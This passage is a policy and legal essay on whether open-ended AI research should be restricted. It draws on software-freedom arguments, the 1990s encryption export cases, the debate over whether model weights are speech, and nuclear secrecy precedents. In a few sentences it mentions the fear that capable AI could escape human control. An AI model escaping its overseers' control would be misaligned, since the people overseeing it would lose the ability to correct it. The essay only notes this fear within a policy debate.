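# Should open-ended AI research be restricted? The freedom to build and publish software, and its limits

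## The freedom to build and publish software, and what restricting AI research would mean

In most democracies a person needs no licence to write a computer program, run it or give it away, whereas a drug maker or a nuclear plant needs a permit. The law punishes fraud and break-ins whether or not the offender used a computer, and a few controls cover particular kinds of software. Many developers also treat this freedom as a principle, the software-freedom norm, which holds that people may write, run and publish software by default and that anyone who wants to restrict this must justify it.

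Artificial intelligence strains the norm that people can build and publish software without permission. A large AI model is software, but developers don't write it line by line. They write a comparatively short training program, run it on a huge body of data using thousands of specialised chips, and obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the working system together with its architecture. Companies spend billions of dollars on this training, and some of the researchers involved think the results could one day cause a catastrophe. Governments have therefore begun to ask whether people should need permission for part of this work.

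The dispute is over open-ended capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable in general rather than to build a tool for one bounded task. Training a program to spot tumours on mammograms is bounded work, while looking for ways to make language models reason better about any subject is open-ended. The two kinds of research overlap, because a faster training algorithm invented for the mammogram program may also speed up the training of language models. The definition also depends on what the researchers are trying to do, which an inspector cannot determine from their code. A law that relied on it would need a proxy, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run.

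### Where the norm came from

The oldest source is the hacker culture of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where "hacker" meant an inventive programmer. In 1959 students from the model railway club were slipping into the room that housed an IBM computer to program it. The MIT hackers kept good programs on tapes in a drawer for any of them to take out and improve. The journalist Steven Levy wrote down their unspoken code in his 1984 book *Hackers*, which held that access to computers should be total, information should be free, and people should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. Sharing cost little when manufacturers earned their money from hardware and included the software at no charge. Once software became a product, the culture split, and the freedom to write software began to separate from the custom of sharing it. Bill Gates wrote an open letter complaining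 that hobbyists copied his version of the BASIC language without paying.

The free software movement, which the MIT programmer Richard Stallman founded in the early 1980s, tried to combine the two. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every user of a program should have: to run it, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. The freedom to run a program "as you wish, for any purpose" is numbered 0 because the movement had already numbered the other three when it noticed that this one was more basic. It applies to any person or organisation, on any computer, and the user need not tell the developer or anyone else.

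Freedom 0 limits what developers can put in a licence, but it gives nobody immunity from the state. Stallman pointed out in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that someone who commits fraud with a free program still faces prosecution. The GNU Project accepts that developers cannot override export controls, and asks only that they not make compliance a condition of the licence. The movement also claims no right to other people's programs. According to the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, a person who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs nobody.

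Stallman's case against usage restrictions is also largely practical. A free operating system combines hundreds of components from different authors. If one author forbade meat processing and another forbade military use, nobody could rely on the whole system for anything. A licence condition against torture would fail because it would have to be enforced in the courts of the state that tortures. Neither objection applies to a statute, which is one rule for everybody. Stallman's comparison with pens applies more broadly. He argues that the maker of a pen should have no power over what people write with it, even if someone writes an order to torture a dissident. Stallman does leave developers one way to influence use, which is to choose which functions to build. But developers of general-purpose AI largely give up that choice, because abilities emerge from training and the useful and dangerous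 ones tend to emerge together.

The claim against the state comes from a separate policy idea, "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer defended it in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), a book for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre. He argued that the law should allow experiments with new technologies unless those who want a preventive rule can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. His main example is the internet. Until the early 1990s the United States barred commercial use of the network, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over its forerunner was illegal. The Clinton administration opened the network to business and declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead. Online shops, search engines and social networks followed.

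That episode does show how large the unseen losses from a ban can be. It is weaker evidence about private research, because the government had paid for the network it had closed to business. It also concerns a technology whose failures people could mostly repair afterwards.

In a 2023 post, John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, praised open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and pass on, because it gives hospitals and students the same tools as the most powerful companies. He recalled the 1990s, when the US government fought the spread of strong encryption and people wore the forbidden code on T-shirts. In the spirit of the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, he proposed that "congress should make no law abridging the freedom to release open source software". The proposal has no exceptions, but it protects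 only the release of software. It does not cover buying chips, training a model, or selling access to a model whose weights are kept secret.

Others have put the point more mildly. *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, urged governments not to outlaw open source or stifle it with regulation. *Software Freedom as Civic Care*, by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (writing as audreyt), cited a precedent from 1602, Oxford's Bodleian Library, which keeps its books where readers can open them and where marginal notes grow into new editions.

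### Four grounds for the norm

Defenders of the norm appeal to expression, to ownership and autonomy, to free inquiry, and to the social benefit of decentralised building. People tend to mix these four arguments together, but separating them is useful because a lone programmer, a university group and a company spending billions on training cannot all rely on the same ones.

The argument from expression is that code communicates ideas. Zuzanna Warso extended this argument to AI models in Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), reasoning that models encode patterns and knowledge, so limiting their sharing interferes with free expression under the First Amendment and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Warso compares an open model to a book on how to set up a life-sciences laboratory, which nobody should ban just because a malicious reader could misuse it.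 The step from code to weights is the doubtful one, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes weights or can read through billions of them for their meaning.

Anyone who publishes can use this argument, including hobbyists, universities and corporations. A company that keeps its weights secret communicates nothing by training them, though it can still invoke its customers' speech rights. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argued that the constitutional problem lies in rules that affect human speakers, writers, viewers, listeners or readers. Reason's *Life, Liberty, and the Right To Shitpost* defends generative AI on the same grounds, as a tool that ordinary people use to draw, write and mock the powerful.

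A simpler argument, based on ownership and autonomy, is that a computer belongs to its buyer, who may run any computation on it. Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, has advocated a "right to compute" for 34 years, and Montana has passed a law under that name. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, goes furthest, defending AI through the constitutional right to bear arms. It warns that if the government's present hold over the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, becomes normal, that hold will be "more destructive to freedom than any gun control law". But the comparison also supports limits on AI, since even people who cherish the right to own a rifle mostly accept that it doesn't extend to heavier weapons.

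This argument applies best to a programmer working alone. A university group mostly works on machines that belong to an institution, often with public money that comes with conditions. A company may own its data centres outright, but the appeal to personal autonomy weakens as the property gets larger. People can cook in their own kitchens without a permit, but a company needs one to run its own oil refinery.

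Free inquiry covers asking questions, running experiments and telling others the results. Hobbyists have the same claim to it as universities. Daniel Jeffries wrote in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that opponents of open-source AI would leave people with models that are locked behind corporate firewalls and limit what their users can do, think or say. Companies that do not publish have a weaker claim to free inquiry, because much of the case for it rests on other people's ability to check and use the findings. Scientists also accept limits on experiments that they would never accept on ideas. Ethics boards review research on human subjects, and laboratories handle dangerous pathogens under biosafety rules. Training a very large model is more like running an experiment than expressing an idea.

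The remaining argument is about consequences. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that broad participation lets more people find and counter threats, as happened in computer security, and that rules which centralise AI in the name of safety risk creating the large differences of power that have historically led to violence and subservience. Ben Brooks, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Real Threat Behind Closed AI Models* (2026), argued that open source can make the information economy more transparent and competitive. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has money in AI companies, cites Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo's observation that the open-source community gets results on home machines nearly as good as those of the huge models. Schneier and Waldo were writing about smaller models, however. Although code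 costs almost nothing to copy, hobbyists still cannot afford the chips needed to train the strongest systems.

This argument is about decentralised builders, such as lone programmers and university groups. It covers a company only to the extent that the company releases models for others to build on, and a company that trains its models privately is itself a concentration of power. This is also the only one of the four arguments that evidence could reverse. If open models helped attackers more than defenders, the same reasoning would favour restriction.

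### Where a restriction can bite

Building and using an AI system takes several steps, and a government can intervene at any of them.

- Buying chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.
- Training. A 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, aired the idea of a licence to build AI products. The campaign group behind Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* objected that compliance costs would hinder competition and that China would close the gap.
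- Research on methods. Some proposed treaties against superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, would forbid work on more efficient training algorithms.
- Publishing methods. The best-known precedent comes from biology: in 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave key methods out of papers on bird flu.
- Releasing weights. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, whose proposal Open Future was answering, wanted developers to keep some highly capable future models closed, with licensing, liability law or fines to back this up.
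- Deployment, or offering a finished model to customers. In 2026 the White House drew up a framework for government access to top models before release, and kept its terms secret. Techdirt relayed reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared tighter restrictions would cement the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Use. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "high-risk" applications, an approach that *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* recommends over limits on development.

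The four arguments protect these steps to very different degrees. The argument from expression is strongest for publishing methods, arguable for releasing weights, and almost irrelevant to buying chips. Ownership covers the chips and whatever their owner runs on them, but it does little for a researcher whose paper the government wants to suppress. Free inquiry protects research on methods, the publication of that research, and small experimental training runs. The argument from social benefit centres on weights, because those are what other people build on. All four arguments protect commercial deployment least, because states have long regulated what companies sell to the public.

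A rule that covered only very large chip purchases or training runs would leave hobbyists and universities mostly free to build and publish software, while a ban on research into methods would restrict the core of that freedom for everyone. But limits on chips can also restrict research and publication, because someone who cannot get chips cannot run the experiment and has nothing to publish. And a fixed limit on computing power that only the largest companies reach today may apply to a university laboratory once chips get cheaper.

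David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in 1980 that people can steer a technology most easily before they know its effects, and find it hard to change once they do. Restricting research means acting early, on forecasts, instead of waiting to regulate uses that have caused visible harm. Defenders of the freedom to build and publish software nearly always prefer to wait and regulate use.

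### The exceptions, and the challenge from catastrophe

Few defenders of this freedom go as far as Carmack's sentence. Most accept laws against fraud, intrusion into other people's computer systems, and software meant to be used as a weapon. Reason also accepts laws against synthetic child sexual abuse images, but wants them to target the people who make and spread the images, without imposing undue liability on AI developers. Laws against fraud and intrusion barely limit the freedom to build and publish software, because they forbid conduct and the same program stays legal for other people to use. The weapons exception restricts the software itself, which is why disputes over files such as those for printable guns have been so bitter.

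General-purpose AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these exceptions. A model that can find flaws in software can help people repair the software or attack it, and its developer may have no harmful purpose.

Thierer calls permissionless innovation a default, not an absolute. Governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas, and Thierer thinks precaution might make sense where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Thierer would let experiments continue where the alleged harm is improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial.

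Some people argue that open-ended AI research may fall under this exception to the norm because it could lead to catastrophe. They hold that sufficiently capable AI could escape human control, or give a few people the means to kill on a vast scale, and that humanity might not get a second try. If they are right, restricting research only after harm is proven would be too late.

Thierer's two lists do not settle the matter because they leave out the mixed case of a harm that would plainly be irreversible and catastrophic, but whose probability and timing are disputed. Open Future took the sceptical side of that dispute in 2023. Warso regarded existential fears about AI as mainly speculation and argued that legislators need concrete evidence to limit expression.

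### How US courts test a restriction

In the United States, whether a restriction is constitutional depends largely on whether it limits speech and when it applies. A prior restraint is a government ban or permit requirement that applies before something is published. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, reasoning that they keep material from the public entirely, which a penalty after publication does not. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. A law that required researchers to get a permit before posting a paper on training methods would clearly be a prior restraint. Requiring a permit to post model weights would be one only if weights count as speech.

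For restrictions on speech more generally, courts look at what the rule targets. Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of rule that might apply to AI. A viewpoint-based rule restricts particular opinions, such as a ban on chatbots that criticise the president. A content-based rule can be neutral between viewpoints but still restrict a subject, such as a ban on chatbots discussing elections. A content-neutral rule applies regardless of what is said, such as a cap on the electricity a data centre may use.

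Rules that restrict speech because of its content generally face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little speech beyond what that interest requires, and few rules survive this test. Content-neutral rules that still burden speech, including those that target code's function rather than its expressive content, face intermediate scrutiny. This requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit, and many rules pass. Restrictions that do not burden speech, arguably including limits on buying chips, are easier still to uphold.

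Preventing mass death would surely count as a compelling interest. Under strict scrutiny, a government defending an AI law would have more trouble proving that the danger is real and that a narrower rule would not be enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, the same law might be upheld. How courts classify code can therefore decide the case. American courts first had to classify it when the government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s.

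## Encryption export controls in the 1990s and the question of whether code is speech

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies long kept the science largely to themselves, and when universities and companies took it up, the United States kept treating it as military equipment. The US Munitions List, which names goods that need a State Department licence to export, covered software that could keep information secret, along with tanks and body armour. EPIC, a privacy group, explained in a brief for one of the lawsuits that publishing a listed item required a licence, just as shipping it did. Anyone who published without a licence risked criminal charges.

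William Lowell, who ran the State Department's licensing office, told the courts that the government controlled encryption exports to protect its intelligence gathering. The United States gathers intelligence from foreign communications, he said, and the spread of encryption would help its targets, including terrorists and drug smugglers, hide what they were saying.

The internet made the rules much more restrictive, because a program posted on a website is immediately available abroad. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose new rules counted posting encryption software online as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. Commerce exempted other software that was already public, came out of basic research or was available from foreign suppliers, but it did not extend any of these exemptions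 to encryption. In June 2026 the same department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether he had broken the export law. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether he had. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book. The government generally did not restrict the export of printed matter, and a reader in another country could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

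### The same code in a book and on a disk

Phil Karn, a software engineer, tested this difference between paper and disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a "defense article". He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

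In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belong on the Munitions List, so Richey would not consider whether it made sense to classify the disk but not the book. The bar did not cover constitutional claims, but he rejected those too, holding that the rule was content-neutral and passed the O'Brien test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. Richey thought Congress and the president should settle the underlying disagreement over whether the technology endangered national security.

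The government had an argument for treating the disk differently from the book. The U.S. Department of State's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* stressed Karn's concession that the code on the disk was only a few steps away from a working encryption program. A reader of the book had to type the code in first. But any foreign intelligence service could have hired someone to type it, and Karn subtitled his own account, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, "Only Americans Can Type!"

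Karn appealed, and *Karn case challenging crypto rules* (McCullagh, 1997) described the hearing as a battle of metaphors over whether an encryption algorithm was more like a tank's guidance system or a Shakespeare sonnet. Copyright and patent law don't settle the question either. *Code as Speech*, an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, pointed out that a programmer can copyright source code like a book and patent it like a machine. The appeals court sent Karn's case back without resolving it because the Commerce Department had just taken over licensing encryption exports.

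### Bernstein and the licence to publish

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, a common computing tool that turns an input into a short, fixed-length output. Bernstein thought this absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. He described it in a mathematical paper and in less than four printed pages of source code, and later wrote out the code's steps in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of these. After he sued in 1995, it dropped the requirement for the paper but not for the code or the English instructions.

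A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). They began by considering whether he could challenge the rules as a whole without first applying for a licence. Courts allow this when a licensing scheme gives officials wide discretion over speech. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, and the majority thought this hardly limited its discretion.

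The panel then concluded that source code is expression when cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. Programmers write source code in languages that people can read, and a computer cannot run it until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes.

The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. The panel answered that the code must be compiled first and, more importantly, that expression does not lose its protection because it has a practical function. It added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

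The government also compared its export rules to general laws such as building codes. A city could misuse building permits to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but it would rarely have the chance, so courts wait for evidence of actual misuse. The panel thought the export rules were different because they regularly subjected scientific writing to review by a censor.

Courts can still uphold a licensing scheme for speech if it has strict safeguards, such as a short deadline and prompt review by a court. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court. The panel therefore struck the rules down as a prior restraint. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to the nation, the narrow ground on which the Supreme Court has suggested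 a ban on publication might be allowed.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use encryption code to express ideas, but argued that most people who want the code intend to encrypt their messages with it and have no interest in reading it. He therefore saw exporting it as conduct, like supplying a tool. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with the majority, acknowledged the force of this view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

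The ruling was much narrower than the slogan "code is speech". The panel said much software is surely not expressive. It gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none, and it did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. It objected to a licensing scheme with vague criteria, no firm deadline and no appeal to a court, and Congress could fix those faults.

### Junger and Corley: protected, but open to regulation

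Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that the export controls covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence to export it electronically. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class.

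In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, reversing a trial judge who had decided that the function of encryption code outweighed whatever it expressed. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function would still matter when a court weighed the government's reasons for regulating it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce them in a direct and material way. The judges thought national security could outweigh free speech, but the record did not show whether it did here. They returned the case to the trial court because the Commerce Department had just changed its export rules.

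The Sixth Circuit protected code because it conveys ideas about programming. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that everything conveys ideas about itself. Handing someone a padlock to take apart is the best way to explain how it works, and robbing a bank teaches a person a lot about bank robbery, but neither act is speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, took up Kerr's objection and concluded that code counts as speech only when people use it as they use other forms of communication.

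First Amendment protection for code may do little to help a publisher, as *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows. Eric Corley ran a hacker magazine whose website posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed that the First Amendment applied to the code. But because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against distributing the program.

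### How far the precedent reaches

The best-known of these rulings has no legal force. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its May opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the government exempted most publicly available encryption source code from the licence requirement. Karn let a court dismiss his case as moot, writing that he had got everything he wanted in practice. Bernstein continued, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that backed his suit, lists a new complaint from January 2002. But no appeals court ever replaced the withdrawn opinion.

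*Junger* and *Corley* bind the federal trial courts in their own regions. Together they establish that source code can be speech, and that the government may still regulate what the code does. The Supreme Court has never decided whether code is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) found that courts since *Bernstein* have often upheld rules on software, usually because the rules were aimed at the software's function. In 2008, for example, a judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although the engineer argued that code is speech.

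The government changed the encryption export rules itself, after years of lawsuits and pressure from industry. This left the main question open, and the cases did not establish a constitutional right to publish any program.

### What officials feared and what happened

The encryption dispute also tests official forecasts. Lowell had predicted that the spread of encryption would deprive the United States of intelligence. By EFF's account, the government told the appeals court in 1997 that posting two pages of Snuffle code would damage national security, and the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) submitted a declaration in support. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption products, and former intelligence managers predicted the opposite, arguing that the controls themselves harmed national security by weakening the protection of American computers and encouraging foreign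 companies to build the good software.

After 2000, strong encryption became routine in web browsers, online payments and phones. Criminals and terrorists use it too, as Lowell expected, and police forces have complained for years about messages they cannot read even with a warrant. But nobody has publicly traced a national catastrophe to the change in the rules. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was still collecting communications on a vast scale, partly by finding ways around encryption. Encryption did make officials' work harder, as they had predicted, but this does not seem to have justified the controls. Outsiders cannot tell, however, how much intelligence the agencies lost.

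One reason for the error also applies to AI. Lowell's office was responsible for preventing harm from exports, but it had no comparable duty to count the benefits of secure online shopping or private email, most of which did not exist yet. A regulator deciding whether to allow AI research would likewise take the blame for a disaster but not for a medicine that nobody discovered.

Beyond that, the episode is weak evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe. It is a single case, and defenders of the freedom to publish software often cite it because it ended well. The possible damage from encryption was also more limited, because a government that cannot read a message can still follow suspects, recruit informants or break into a phone. The catastrophes people fear from advanced AI might leave governments no such alternatives.

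The evidence about superintelligence is also weaker. Officials in the 1990s knew what encryption software did but were guessing about its effects on society. People forecasting the effects of superintelligence also have to guess what the technology will be able to do. That uncertainty makes both their forecasts, as a basis for a ban, and confident reassurance less reliable.

### Whether model weights are speech

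The encryption cases were about short programs that people wrote for one another to read. Rozenshtein argued that model weights fall outside the First Amendment because they are not written for people to read. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code for a small model, but even an expert cannot understand its weights by reading them. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something, so he considers them closer to object code than to source code.

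Rozenshtein allowed for exceptions. If someone released weights to protest regulation, a court would have to take the message into account. A restriction that stopped people from using AI models at all could also violate their rights, in the same way as a ban on selling a video game. He thought this unlikely to matter much, because most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. But the exception would grow if more people came to rely on models they run themselves. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Securing the Weights*. They treated distributing weights as conduct but accepted that people may have a right to receive a model's outputs.

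Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that a language model's weights have a stronger claim to protection as speech than the algorithms that run it. He treats the algorithms as instructions, which courts usually give the government more room to regulate, and the weights as data representing a huge collection of human writing that developers selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis thinks curating a language model deserves the same protection, so laws on its size, development or release should face strict scrutiny. He does not extend this argument to models trained on protein folding or board game moves.

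Paradis responded to the objection that nobody can read a model's weights by saying that nobody can read the etchings on a compact disc either, and that music is protected speech even though it has no literal meaning. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, so the developer's choices convey a point of view.

The comparison with a compact disc is the weak part of this argument. A disc decodes into one recording that somebody chose to publish, whereas a set of weights can produce an unlimited number of texts, many of which contradict each other and most of which nobody has chosen. Paradis acknowledges this difference but sees no basis in existing law for treating it as decisive. That is a fair reading of unsettled law, but a court that agreed would be extending *NetChoice* to a very different kind of object.

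The outputs of a model are easier to defend as speech. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argued that people have a right to receive them, whatever one thinks of the companies. He compared this to the right Americans won in 1965 to receive foreign propaganda by post without having to ask the post office to deliver it. However, a federal judge has doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Even if Barthold is right, a ban on releasing weights might be lawful if people could still get the same outputs another way.

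Mark and Scher took a middle position, arguing that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model but probably not its weights. They favour restricting the release of dangerous models, so they had no obvious motive to overstate the protection of algorithms. Their case on weights is weaker than they suggest, because they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code when it left the question open. But their conclusion does not depend on that point. It fits the reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, which protected code because people use it to explain ideas to one another, and it is the most likely outcome if courts follow those cases.

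### A paper, a training program and a weights file

Suppose a researcher invents a better training method, writes a paper about it, and publishes the training code and the weights of the resulting language model. The three views would treat these as follows.

| View | Paper on the method | Training code | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are instructions to a machine | Protected | Protected as a way of conveying ideas, but government may regulate its function | Not speech, with a few exceptions |
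| Language models are pure speech | Protected, though instructions may get less protection | Usually intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Algorithms are probably speech and weights are not | Protected, and a ban before publication is presumptively invalid | Probably protected, perhaps less so for a company | Probably not protected |

The paper has the strongest claim to protection as speech on any of these views. Paradis notes that courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions for evading taxes or making illegal drugs, and a methods paper consists partly of instructions. But those instructions were for crimes, and training a model is legal. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research as secret would be a prior restraint and would survive only if the government could show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They doubt the government has such evidence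 about AI. Researchers can still withhold their own work, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 with their methods for finding weaknesses in encryption.

The training code most resembles Snuffle. People write it, read it and learn from it, and it also does something when run. The case for restricting it is in one respect weaker than it was for encryption, because anyone with a home computer could use an encryption program, but the code for training a frontier model is of little use without thousands of chips and enormous amounts of data. Under the test in *Junger*, the government would have to explain how suppressing the code would directly reduce the danger when it could control the chips instead.

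The weights file is more like Karn's disk, because a person with suitable hardware can run it within minutes. But Karn could point to a book containing the same code. Weights have no readable equivalent, and even a fairly small model with ten billion weights would fill ten million pages if printed at a thousand numbers per page.

Even if model weights count as speech, a government could probably require a licence to release the most dangerous models. Mark and Scher think such a scheme could survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They expect courts to accept a fear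 of AI-assisted biological weapons more readily than a fear that AI will escape human control, which some judges may find too abstract.

Training is easier to regulate than publishing. A permit for very large training runs would apply to a costly physical operation and would not require officials to read anyone's work, so it would resemble the building permits that the Ninth Circuit contrasted with export licences. A developer could still challenge the permit if officials used it to punish the company for its opinions, but would probably need evidence of this.

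## The hydrogen bomb article and the bird flu experiments

In 1979, American officials tried to hold back a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and in 2011 they tried to hold back two scientific papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. Unlike the encryption disputes, which were about programs that people could run, these disputes were about writing, and officials feared what readers could learn from it. An improved method for training AI is also knowledge that other people can use, so these disputes show how far a government can go to contain an idea.

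### Information that is secret from birth

Nuclear physicists began withholding their work before any government asked them to. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months many physicists saw that this might lead to a bomb. Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, urged colleagues not to publish papers on fission, so that Nazi Germany could not use them. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the plan failed in 1939 because not everyone would join. In April 1940 an American admiral suggested that the scientists impose any censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June a committee of scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication. It promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit for their discoveries.

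One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is one of the best historical cases for withholding research, since few people had the knowledge and a dangerous rival needed it. But the benefit also depended on a German mistake that the Americans could not have counted on.

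Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft would have left basic science free and controlled only "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and the final act covered nearly everything by creating a category called restricted data. This included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power.

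Officials describe restricted data as "born classified" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official decides they should be. The born-classified rule applies even to private citizens who have never seen a government file. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the design.

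A similar law for AI would face the same difficulty that defeated the first draft, because a general insight into how models learn is both basic science and a practical step towards a more capable system. The Department of Energy later partly avoided this problem for research on isotope separation. It let people work openly on new methods until one showed a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities of bomb material. An AI rule could likewise apply only once a method had produced a dangerous capability, though by then the researchers might already have shared the method.

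Secrecy can also cause harm. During World War II, managers told each worker on the atomic bomb project only what the job required. Quist writes that this delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Controls can also remain after the reasons for them are gone. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined orders that stopped inventors from disclosing what was in their patent applications. Orders from the Korean War emergency could stay in effect without review until 1979, and between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force throughout two decades. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

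### The case against *The Progressive*

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned him to write about nuclear secrecy. He spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb's main parts work together. He visited weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed employees, but had no security clearance and no access to classified documents. Morland and his editors wanted to show that the bomb's workings were not actually secret and that classification mainly kept the public out of the debate.

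In February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to check the facts. Officials answered that a significant portion was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee, granted an order against publishing the technical passages. Warren (1979) wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," since building one takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner. Only five countries then had a hydrogen bomb, although the United States had first exploded one some 26 years earlier.

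The defendants replied that everything in the article was already public. Warren relied on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the open literature did not reveal the design. Warren also thought that putting scattered facts together takes skill, so an article could add to the danger even if many of its facts were already public.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal a bad law and a higher court can correct a judge. If he wrongly allowed it, he might open the way to nuclear war, in which case "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot". He called this a "disparity of risk". He added that people did not need details of how the bomb is built to debate nuclear policy.

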